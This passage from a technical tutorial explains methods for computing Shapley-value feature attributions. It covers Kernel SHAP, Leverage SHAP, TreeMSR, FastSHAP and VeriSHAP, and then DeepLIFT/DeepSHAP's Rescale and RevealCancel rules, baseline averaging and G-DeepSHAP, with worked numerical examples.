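The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so the simplest way to estimate it is to average over a random sample of orders, which is called permutation sampling. The program starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time in a random order, and records how much v changes at each step. Each order requires computing n + 1 payoffs and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. The program repeats this with new orders and averages the results.

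The changes along any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy local accuracy even after a single order. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual attributions are right, and after one order they may be far from the true values. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

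Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. The sickness score has only two orders, each the reverse of the other, so one pair gives the exact values. More generally, pairing helps because the joint effect of two features goes to whichever arrives second, so averaging an order with its reverse gives each feature half. If a model's features interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley value of every feature, however many there are. Joint effects of three or more features still require averaging over more orders.

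### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, estimates all the values together by fitting a linear function to a sample of payoffs. It works as follows:

1. Draw a subset S of the features, leaving out the empty set and the full set.
2. Compute the marginal payoff v(S) by averaging the model's output over the background set.
3. Do this for many subsets, and give each one a weight π(S), the Shapley kernel.
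4. Find the attributions that minimise the weighted squared error, while making them add up to the right total.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

and the kernel is

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With four features, the weights are:

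| Features in S | Number of subsets | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | – |

An infinite weight forces the fit to match that payoff exactly. Lundberg and Lee explain that a program can avoid infinite weights by imposing the two matches directly, which gives the fixed term v(∅) and the sum constraint. Programs usually draw subsets with probability proportional to the kernel and count every draw equally, which has the same effect as weighting them.

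In the sickness score there are only two subsets to fit, the fever alone and the cough alone. Each has a payoff of 5, and the attributions must add up to 2. The best fit under that constraint gives each symptom 1, which is its Shapley value. This fit is a very poor description of the payoffs, since it predicts 1 for a fever alone when the score is 5. The coefficients are still right, because the kernel ensures that the best fit gives the Shapley values however badly a linear function matches the payoffs.

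To see how, we can solve the least-squares problem over all the subsets. The solution is

$$\phi_i = C+\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\pi(S)\,[v(S)-v(\emptyset)]$$

where the sum runs over every subset that contains feature i except the full set, and C is a constant that makes the attributions add up correctly. Take the three men whose quiz scores were 5, 4 and 0. With three players every weight is 1/3, so each payoff in the sum counts for half. The best player belongs to three of these subsets, each with a payoff of 5, which gives 7.5. The second player gets half of 4 + 5 + 4, or 6.5, and the third gets half of 0 + 5 + 4, or 4.5. These add up to 18.5 instead of 5, so C is −4.5, and the result is 3, 2 and 0 as before.

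The formula also shows that Kernel SHAP uses its runs efficiently, because each payoff affects the estimate for every feature, whereas a marginal contribution affects only one feature's estimate.

When the program samples subsets, its answer depends on which ones it draws. If it draws only the fever, the best fit is 5 for the fever and −3 for the cough, with no error. Paired sampling prevents this by also including the complement of each drawn subset, which contains all the features left out. The complement of the fever is the cough, and adding it brings the answer back to 1 and 1.

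Chen and colleagues compared the main sampling methods on tree models, for which TreeSHAP gives the true values. Kernel SHAP with paired sampling converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. Methods that sample separately for each feature did better on a dataset with 280 features. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because these methods can stop using runs on features whose contributions hardly vary. To check, they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, and the methods that adapt in this way were affected least.

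### Leverage SHAP

Kernel SHAP uses its kernel both to weight the regression and to sample subsets, but the theory requires only the weighting. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) call sampling with the kernel a heuristic and sample by leverage scores instead.

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, chooses subsets using a standard statistical measure called leverage. The leverage of a data point measures how much it can pull the fitted line towards itself, and a good sample for a regression should favour points with high leverage. Calculating leverage normally requires going through all the data, which here would mean all 2ⁿ subsets, but Musco and Witter proved that the leverage of a subset is 1 divided by the number of subsets of the same size. The program therefore picks a size between 1 and n − 1 at random, with every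 size equally likely, then picks a subset of that size and adds its complement. It never uses the same subset twice, and it adjusts the regression weights to account for this sampling.

With four features, this changes little. Kernel SHAP draws subsets of one, two and three features with probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, while Leverage SHAP draws each size a third of the time. With 30 features, Kernel SHAP draws single features nearly eight times as often as subsets of 15, while Leverage SHAP still draws every size equally often.

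Leverage SHAP also comes with a guarantee. For a fixed chance of failure, a number of payoffs that grows roughly as n log n + n/ε is enough for the squared error of the fit to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. For the attributions themselves, this means that

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where φ̂ is the vector of estimates and γ measures how badly the best linear function fits the payoffs. The guarantee is therefore weakest for models whose features interact strongly, which are often the ones that most need explaining. Musco and Witter found that the error of all the regression methods really did grow with γ. Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee when they first submitted the paper, though later work has supplied one.

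In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP, which already uses paired sampling and avoids some repeated draws. The gain varied a lot between datasets. With ten payoffs per feature, the average relative squared error fell from 0.0030 to 0.0002 on the California dataset but only from 0.023 to 0.014 on the Communities dataset. Pairing mattered more than the new probabilities. Musco and Witter report that it cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

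### Fitting trees to the payoffs

Since a linear function can be a poor fit, one option is to fit something more flexible. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this with a method called TreeMSR, which relies on Shapley's additivity axiom. For any function f of the subsets,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

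TreeMSR trains a collection of decision trees f to predict v(S) from the list of features in S, then computes the Shapley values of the trees exactly. To correct for the trees' errors, it uses sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the payoffs and the trees' predictions. Each sampled difference counts towards the features in S and against the features outside it, so the method uses every run for every feature. The random error is smaller when the trees fit well, because the differences are smaller, but the estimate is right on average even when they fit badly.

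The method splits the sampled subsets into ten parts, trains the trees on nine, uses the tenth for the correction, and repeats this for each part. Checking the trees on the same subsets used to train them would make their errors look too small.

With 40 payoffs per feature, TreeMSR's average squared error over eight datasets was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The difference from Leverage SHAP varied widely by dataset, with TreeMSR's error about 280 times lower on a US health survey but slightly higher on a dataset of house prices. With very few payoffs, the trees have too little data to learn from and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

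A more serious concern is that the results on the larger datasets may not carry over to neural networks. Witter and colleagues needed models whose true Shapley values they could compute, so they explained tree models on those datasets. A method that fits trees to the payoffs has an advantage when the payoffs come from trees.

### FastSHAP

All of these methods start from scratch for each input, which is wasteful when explaining thousands of predictions from the same model. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a second neural network, the explainer, which takes an input and returns all its attributions in one pass.

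FastSHAP trains its explainer network with Kernel SHAP's squared error as the loss, so training doesn't require the true Shapley values that the network is meant to estimate. At each step, the program draws an input, an output class and a random subset S of the features, with S drawn according to the Shapley kernel. The explainer outputs an attribution for each feature. If the attributions don't add up to v(N) − v(∅), the program divides the gap equally among the features. It then compares the sum of the attributions for the features in S with v(S) − v(∅) and adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

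For any given input, the Shapley values are the attributions with the lowest average loss over all subsets. A sufficiently flexible explainer network with enough data would therefore learn to return them exactly, even though no single training step provides the correct attributions. The explainer can also apply what it learns from one input to similar ones. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues drew between 32 and 64 subsets per input during training and used paired sampling there too.

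The FastSHAP paper tested its explainer on census records (12 features), company bankruptcies (96) and news articles (60). Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass. On a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, FastSHAP was accurate with baseline, marginal and conditional payoffs.

By default, FastSHAP uses the conditional version of v(S), which it gets from another network trained to approximate the original model's predictions from inputs with some features masked. The accuracy tests used this network's outputs as the payoffs, so they measure how well the explainer divides those payoffs, but not whether the payoffs were right.

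FastSHAP also needs many evaluations to train its explainer before it can explain anything, so it makes sense only for a model with many predictions to explain. Users who doubt an explanation can't improve it by running the explainer for longer, as they could with a sampling method. They also can't detect a bad explanation by checking local accuracy, because the program always adjusts the attributions to add up to the correct total. Chen and colleagues add that the attributions vary from one training run to another. FastSVERL later applied a similar approach to reinforcement learning agents.

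### Provable bounds with VeriSHAP

None of these estimates comes with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues (ICML 2026), computes such ranges and, given enough time, narrows them to the exact values.

VeriSHAP uses techniques from neural network verification, a field that aims to prove statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs, such as that no slight change to an image can alter its classification. The basic method passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between −1 and 2. After a ReLU, it lies between 0 and 2. More refined methods get tighter bounds by passing linear functions through the network instead of intervals.

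To apply this to feature i, VeriSHAP groups the subsets of the other features into branches. Each branch has a list of included features and a list of excluded features, and contains every subset that agrees with both. The algorithm represents each feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and lets undecided features range from 0 to 1. Passing these ranges through the network gives lower and upper bounds on i's marginal contribution that hold for every subset in the branch.

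The algorithm also needs the total Shapley weight of the branch. With a included features and b excluded ones, this is

$$\Lambda=\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

which is the probability that, in a random order, all the included features arrive before i and all the excluded ones after it. Multiplying each branch's bounds by its weight and adding up the results gives bounds on the SHAP value.

VeriSHAP starts with one branch, in which no feature other than i has been included or excluded yet. Suppose the branch's bounds show only that i's marginal contribution lies between −2 and 6. VeriSHAP then picks another feature j and splits the branch in two, with j included in one half and excluded from the other. Each half has a weight of 1/2. If the contribution lies between −2 and 0 when j is included and between 4 and 6 when it is excluded, the SHAP value must lie between 1 and 3. The algorithm keeps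 splitting, starting with the branches that add most to the remaining uncertainty. A branch needs no further splitting once its two bounds meet, however many subsets it contains.

For a linear model, the bounds meet before any splitting because a feature's marginal contribution is the same in every subset. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its branches can also close early. In the worst case, VeriSHAP still goes through every subset, as expected from the hardness result.

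Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid and explained the network's score for the digit 4, using a black baseline (all zeros). VeriSHAP found the exact values of all 64 regions in 34 seconds, despite there being 2⁶⁴ subsets, because the payoff was constant across huge numbers of them. The baseline probably helped, since removing a region that is already black changes nothing.

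The tests on tabular data are a better guide to what VeriSHAP can usually do. They used marginal values with 100 background rows, and the times below are medians over ten inputs. Brute force here means an optimised program that tries every subset. "Within 10%" means the middle of each range is at most 10% of the network's output away from the true value. A dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded ten minutes.

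| Dataset | Features | Brute force | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| BreastCancer | 30 | – | 49 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – |

Exact computation therefore stops at 25 features, or about 34 million subsets, which is 32 times as many as brute force could handle on the same hardware. The bounds extend to the 2⁶⁰ subsets of the Sonar data, but a margin of 10% would reveal only features that stand out strongly. If all 60 features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it. In a separate test on one Sonar input, VeriSHAP reduced the margin to 1.1% in 400 seconds.

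The number of features also doesn't reliably predict how long VeriSHAP will take. It failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features, all fewer than Sonar has. The networks in these tests were small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 units. Wide bounds at the start usually mean a long wait, which gives users some warning.

### Testing the estimators on networks

Researchers can use exact values for networks of this size to check the sampling methods on the kind of model to which people most often apply them. Boetius and colleagues did this with a single baseline of average feature values and ran each method 100 times.

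Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as in the earlier tests on trees. A version of TreeMSR that fits a linear function did about as well as Leverage SHAP, as expected, since the two methods are nearly the same. The accuracy of TreeMSR itself relative to the other methods varied from one dataset to the next. This supports the suspicion that its large lead in the original tests came partly from explaining tree models. On present evidence, Leverage SHAP is the safer choice for a neural network if the user can run the model only a modest number of times.

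VeriSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP and TreeMSR on the Mushroom, Default and Auto data, even when Boetius and colleagues gave those two methods as many samples as their GPU's memory allowed. A single run of either was much faster, but it doesn't show how large its error might be. Running Kernel SHAP 100 times to see how much its answers varied took 346 seconds on the Mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact answer in 25 seconds. The comparison leaves out FastSHAP and DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP avoids sampling subsets by using the network's layers.

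## How does DeepSHAP pass attributions back through a network?

DeepSHAP uses the values of a network's internal units, whereas sampling methods use only its inputs and outputs. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline and compares the two runs at every unit. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the difference in output among the units of each layer until it reaches the features. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced most of this procedure under the name DeepLIFT.

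### Differences instead of slopes

Neural network software can compute the slope of the output with respect to every input in one backward pass, because training needs these slopes. A method known as gradient × input scores each feature by multiplying its slope by its value. Shrikumar and colleagues describe two simple networks for which this method fails.

The first network computes h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and outputs y = 1 − h. The output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the input (1, 1) both gradients are zero, so they give neither feature any credit, although the output would be 0 if both features were 0. Setting one feature to 0 at a time also gives neither any credit, because the other keeps the output at 1.

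The second is a single unit, y = ReLU(x − 10). When x is just below 10, gradient × input assigns x zero. When x is just above 10, it assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the offset, although the output has barely moved from zero.

DeepLIFT avoids both problems by measuring the full change from a baseline (the "reference" in the DeepLIFT paper) to the input. If a unit has the value t on the input and t⁰ on the baseline, its difference is Δt = t − t⁰. With a baseline of zeros, Δy = 1 in the first network, and DeepLIFT divides this between the features. In the second, Δy is the small amount by which x exceeds 10, all of which it assigns to x.

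### Multipliers and the chain rule

Take any units x₁, …, xₙ that together determine the value of a later unit t. DeepLIFT gives each a contribution Cᵢ and requires that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i = \Delta t$$

This is local accuracy for a single baseline. A unit's multiplier is its contribution divided by its own difference from the baseline:

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \frac{C_i}{\Delta x_i}$$

A slope is the same kind of ratio for a tiny change in the input, and multipliers combine across layers just as slopes do. If the features xᵢ feed the hidden units yⱼ, and these feed the output z, the chain rule for multipliers is

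$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

The attributions still sum to the change in the output, Δz. Each feature's attribution is its multiplier times Δxᵢ. The parts of these attributions that pass through hidden unit yⱼ sum to Δyⱼ times that unit's own multiplier, and these products sum to Δz over all the hidden units. A rule that gives the correct total for every component therefore also gives the correct total for the whole network.

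For a weighted sum h = b + Σwᵢxᵢ, the offset b is the same in both runs and cancels, so Δh = ΣwᵢΔxᵢ and the multiplier of xᵢ is its weight wᵢ. A network made only of such sums is a linear model, and the chain rule gives its exact Shapley values. The approximation comes from the nonlinear functions, for which DeepLIFT has two rules.

### The Rescale rule

An activation function y = σ(h) has only one input, so h must get all of Δy. Its multiplier is

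$$m_{h \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}$$

If Δh is close to zero, the division becomes numerically unstable and the program uses the slope of σ instead.

In the first of the two networks above, 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 on the baseline to −1 on the input, while h falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½. Each feature has a weight of −1 in the sum, and h has a weight of −1 in the output, so each feature's multiplier is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so each gets an attribution of ½, which is also its Shapley value.

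The Rescale rule doesn't always give the exact Shapley values. For example, y = ReLU(h), with h = x₁ − x₂, is 2 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). If x₁ changes from its baseline first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and x₂ then lowers it to 2. If x₂ changes first, h falls to −1 and the output stays at 0, then x₁ raises it to 2. The exact Shapley values average over the two orders, giving (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for x₁ and (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 for x₂. Under Rescale, h and y both go from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 3 and −1. These add up to the correct total of 2, but they match only the order in which x₁ changes first.

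Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, attribute the error to Rescale treating the sum and the nonlinearity as separate functions. In the ReLU, h is the only input, so it gets the full change in y. In the sum, each feature's share is proportional to its weight times its difference. Both divisions are exact for their own function, but chaining them doesn't give the Shapley values of the combined function. In the exact calculation, adding x₂ first doesn't change y, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Rescale misses this because it uses only the endpoints h = 0 and h = 2, between which the ReLU is a straight line.

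Rescale also has the advantage of running the network only on the input and the baseline. It avoids the sometimes unrealistic mixtures of the two that exact marginal Shapley values require.

For a single unit, Rescale gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, because the unit's average slope along the straight line from baseline to input is Δy/Δh. With several layers, the two methods can differ. Sarpong and Commey note that the methods coincide in the limit of small changes to the input under restricted conditions, and advise treating them as separate otherwise.

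### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues devised a second rule for cases where positive and negative contributions cancel. RevealCancel first splits Δh into Δh⁺, the sum of all positive terms wᵢΔxᵢ, and Δh⁻, the sum of all negative ones. It then treats the two groups as players who can arrive in either order:

$$\Delta y^{+} = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(h^0+\Delta h^+)-\sigma(h^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(h^0+\Delta h^-+\Delta h^+)-\sigma(h^0+\Delta h^-)\big]$$

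$$\Delta y^{-} = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(h^0+\Delta h^-)-\sigma(h^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(h^0+\Delta h^++\Delta h^-)-\sigma(h^0+\Delta h^+)\big]$$

The positive terms get the multiplier Δy⁺/Δh⁺ and the negative terms get Δy⁻/Δh⁻.

In the example, Δh⁺ is 3 and Δh⁻ is −1. The positive part adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so Δy⁺ = 2.5. The negative part adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so Δy⁻ = −0.5. These are the exact Shapley values, because each group contains just one feature.

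With larger groups, the rule is only approximate. For example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) equals 1 at (1, 3, 3). Again using a baseline of zeros, the attributions are as follows.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.833 | 1.833 | −1.667 |
| RevealCancel | 0.625 | 1.875 | −1.5 |
| Rescale | 1 | 3 | −3 |

RevealCancel comes much closer to the exact values than Rescale does. Its remaining error comes mainly from dividing the positive group's 2.5 between x₁ and x₂ in proportion to their sizes, 1 to 3, while the exact calculation gives x₁ a slightly larger share.

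Chen and colleagues describe the Rescale and RevealCancel rules as versions of one approximation. It sorts a unit's inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's share proportionally among its members. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would be more accurate, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K, and giving every input its own group would require the original sum over subsets.

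Rescale divides credit incorrectly for the minimum of two numbers, which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the minimum is 1. Neither number alone can raise the minimum above zero, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. RevealCancel gives the same split. Rescale gives x₁ a credit of 3 through the direct term and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and gives x₂ the full 1. In general, Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller number, as do gradient × input and integrated gradients.

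Much the same problem arises when a network has to detect two things at once. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, some with inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's outputs had to detect sequences containing both patterns. When they used Rescale in every layer, TAL1 patterns in these sequences sometimes got zero or negative credit for this output. Using RevealCancel in the last hidden layer corrected this. When they also used it in the earlier convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for short patterns, some credit went to letters that were probably noise.

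That noise can appear even when the Shapley values are exact. Suppose a pattern detector computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2) and the input is (3, 2). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 for the input and −2 for a baseline of zeros, so the detector doesn't fire on either. Rescale gives both features zero. RevealCancel gives them the exact Shapley values, +0.5 and −0.5, because x₁ alone would have made the detector fire. A reviewer of the original SHAP paper raised a similar case, in which pixels of white noise get credit from a filter that outputs zero. Rescale is the cruder rule, but it is more useful for someone who wants to ignore detectors that didn't fire.

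### The DeepSHAP algorithm

DeepSHAP combines these rules with a background set. To explain one output f(x):

1. Pick a baseline b from the background set B.
2. Run the network on x and on b, and store the value of every unit in both runs.
3. Give each component its multipliers. For a weighted sum these are the weights, and for an activation function the multiplier is Δy/Δh, or the slope if Δh is nearly zero.
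4. Start at the output with a multiplier of 1 and work backwards through the layers with the chain rule, until every feature i has a multiplier mᵢ(x, b).
5. Multiply each mᵢ(x, b) by the feature's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ.
6. Repeat for every baseline in B and average the results.

In symbols,

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} m_i(x,b)\,(x_i-b_i)$$

For each baseline, DeepSHAP needs roughly one forward pass on the input and the baseline together and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, permutation sampling would need 785 runs of the network per baseline for a single ordering of the pixels. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines, while the random error in the average output shrinks with the square root of that number. The documentation suggests 100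 baselines for a good estimate and 1,000 for a very good one.

Programs can reuse ordinary gradient code, because only the activation functions need different treatment. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, runs the inputs and their baselines through the network in one batch. During the backward pass, it replaces the gradient of each activation function with Δy/Δh, unless |Δh| is below a tolerance (10⁻¹⁰ by default).

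Some components, such as the product of two values a and c, take several inputs but are not weighted sums. Captum divides the change in the product by averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change, as the Shapley value does. Suppose a goes from 1 to 3 and c from 1 to 5, so the product goes from 1 to 15. If a changes first it adds 2, and if it changes second it adds 10, so a gets the average, 6, and c gets the remaining 8. According to comments in Captum's code, the SHAP library divides the change the same way.

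Image networks often include max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Lundberg and Lee showed that sorting the inputs makes it possible to compute the Shapley values of a maximum in time proportional to the square of the number of inputs. They planned for DeepSHAP to use such exact solutions where they existed, instead of rules chosen by intuition. Captum uses a simpler rule, which assigns the change in the maximum to the positions that held the largest value in the two runs. In the quiz game, where the Shapley values were 3, 2 and 0, Captum's rule with a baseline of zeros would give 5, 0 and 0.

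Most implementations also lack RevealCancel. Captum's *DeepLift* supports only the Rescale rule, according to its documentation. The same is true of the SHAP library's DeepExplainer and a third package, DeepExplain, according to the README of the original DeepLIFT code. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes an R package that offers both rules. In most published work, DeepSHAP therefore means Rescale averaged over a background set. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, this gives attributions of 3 and −1.

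For a classifier, the user must also choose whether to explain the probability or the unbounded score from which it is usually computed. The function that converts the score to a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ and the probability is sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.5 at a baseline of zeros. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets an attribution of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, so x₁ gets only 0.25, although its contribution to the score has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the score.

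With several classes, adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature can get a large attribution for one class's score without making that class more likely. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average contribution over all the classes.

### One average baseline or many baselines?

When Lundberg and Lee introduced DeepSHAP in 2017, they suggested using the average input, E[x], as the single reference, the same shortcut they had proposed for linear models. The average over baselines in step 6 came later. Chen and colleagues called the original description, which is only a few lines long, too brief and informal to show exactly how the method differs from DeepLIFT. They interpreted the original method as DeepLIFT with the average of the background set as its baseline.

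In 2019, Chen and colleagues corrected this. They proved the formula given earlier, in which marginal Shapley values are averages over single baselines. A program therefore has to compute the attributions for each baseline and then average them, instead of averaging the baselines first. For a linear model, the two methods give the same result.

The earlier ReLU example, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), shows what goes wrong in a network. Here the background set has two baselines, (4, 0) and (0, 4), which average to (2, 2).

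| Baseline | Output on baseline | ReLU's multiplier | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 1/3 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of the two rows above | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2), the average baseline | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

The network's output is 2, the same as its average output on the two baselines, so the attributions should sum to zero. Averaging the attributions from the two baselines correctly gives zero for each input. Using the average baseline, (2, 2), gives attributions that sum to 2 instead, because the network outputs 0 there. The error comes from assuming that the network's output for the average baseline equals its average output over the baselines. The Rescale rule doesn't cause it, since its attributions are exact for all three baselines in the table.

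The zeros are correct, but a reader who sees only these averages might conclude that neither feature matters. In fact, each feature lowers the output relative to the first baseline and raises it relative to the second.

The theorem concerns exact Shapley values. Averaging Rescale attributions over the background set makes them sum to f(x) minus the average output over that set, but it doesn't remove the errors Rescale makes in dividing each difference among the inputs. The SHAP library can check this sum, which can reveal an operation that the library handles wrongly. But attributions of 3 and −1 would pass the check even if the correct values were 2.5 and −0.5, because both pairs sum to 2.

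Averaging over baselines wasn't entirely new in 2019. Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged over shuffled copies of a DNA sequence, as an alternative to a single baseline of typical letter frequencies. Genomics researchers still work this way. *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from the DNA model analysis package tangermeme, describes averaging over several reference sequences as DeepSHAP's addition to DeepLIFT, and notes that people commonly call the two together DeepLIFT/SHAP.

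The older description, in which the reference is the average input, still appears in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (Bödeker, Kusters and Müller, 2025), which applies DeepSHAP to networks that help correct errors in quantum computers. The paper's formula for the SHAP library multiplies a set of multipliers by the average difference between the input and the background set. This is reliable only if the multipliers are the same for every baseline. In the ReLU example, the average multipliers are 2/3 and −2/3 and the average differences are 1 and −1, so each feature would get 2/3 instead of 0.

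*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) studies models that look for attacks in computer network traffic, and it keeps the Rescale rule but changes the baseline. Its method, PA-DeepLIFT, replaces the usual baseline of zeros with an observed record, because an all-zero record may be meaningless. Rescale suits such data because it evaluates the network only at the input and the baseline, whereas integrated gradients might also need to evaluate it at values between two categories.

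### Chains of different models

The chain rule needs only the attributions of each component, so the components don't have to be layers of one network. Chen and colleagues used this in the third version of the method, published in 2022 as Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP) after a preprint that still called it DeepSHAP. G-DeepSHAP can explain a series of models in which some take the outputs of others as inputs, even if one is a neural network and the next a collection of decision trees. Trees have no useful slopes, so methods that pass slopes backwards can't handle them, but TreeSHAP can supply the Shapley values for that step.

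Suppose the last model in the series uses intermediate scores sⱼ, and its own attribution method gives score j a credit of ψⱼ. An earlier model computes sⱼ from the original features, and its attribution method gives feature i a share φᵢ(sⱼ) of the difference Δsⱼ. The generalized rescale rule multiplies these together:

$$\psi_i = \sum_j \varphi_i(s_j)\,\frac{\psi_j}{\Delta s_j}$$

For example, suppose a bank's model gives an applicant's credit score an attribution of 12. The score is 40 points above the baseline's, with 30 points coming from a record of prompt payment and 10 from the age of the account. Each point is worth 12/40 = 0.3, so prompt payment gets 9 and the age of the account gets 3. DeepSHAP repeats this calculation for each baseline in the background set and averages the results. As with DeepLIFT, if the attributions at every step add up to the right total, so do the final attributions.

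Chen and colleagues prove that the rule is exact if every model in the series is linear, but their proof omits the case where a score is the same for the applicant and the baseline. Δsⱼ is then zero, and the rule sets the ratio to zero. Suppose prompt payment raised the score by 10 points and a new account lowered it by 10. If the bank's model is linear and outputs the score unchanged, their attributions should be +10 and −10, but the rule makes both zero. DeepLIFT avoids this inside a network by using the slope when the difference is close to zero.

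The rule lets companies explain a joint decision without showing each other their models. Chen and colleagues simulated this with data on home equity loan applications. A tree-based fraud model and a neural-network credit model each produced a score, and a bank's tree model combined these with other features to predict repayment. Explaining only the bank's model showed that both scores mattered a great deal, which tells an applicant little. The bank can instead send each company the attribution for its score, and the company can divide it among its own features and return the results. In the simulation, this showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they had missed payments. All the companies must agree to take part and use the same baselines.

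The intermediate attributions can be informative too. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict deaths among participants in a US health survey and fed the networks' predictions into a tree model. For one of the five networks, a higher predicted risk lowered the tree model's prediction. Attributions to the original features would not have revealed this.

### Explaining a model's mistakes

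G-DeepSHAP can also explain a model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, by treating the loss function as one more model at the end of the chain. Once the true label is known, the loss L depends only on the prediction f, so the multiplier for this step is ΔL/Δf. G-DeepSHAP multiplies each feature's attribution for the prediction by this ratio to get its attribution for the loss. If a person died, a feature that lowered their predicted risk made the prediction worse, so it gets a positive share of the loss.

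Chen and colleagues used this to look for a data error they had planted. They trained a tree model to predict deaths using survey data from 1999 to 2008, then tested it on data from 2009 to 2014, in which they had converted the weights for the last four years from kilograms to pounds. The attributions of the predicted risk looked skewed for those years but kept roughly their usual shape, so the error would have been easy to miss. The attributions of the loss revealed the error among people who died, because the inflated weights greatly increased the loss for them. The error remained hidden among survivors because the model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights only made its correct predictions more confident.

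They also found a change they had not planted. A person's blood lead level contributed more to the loss in the later years than in the training data, which helps explain why the model did worse on new data. Like the loss, reconstruction error measures how wrong a network's output is, so a similar approach can explain an autoencoder's anomaly score.

### Groups of features

When a model has thousands of features, such as the activity of individual genes, people may prefer attributions for groups of features. If every feature belongs to exactly one group, summing the attributions within each group preserves the overall total. But sets of related genes often overlap, and many genes belong to no set. The group rescale rule puts the leftover features in a residual group, sums the attributions in each group, and rescales these sums so that they add up to the original total.

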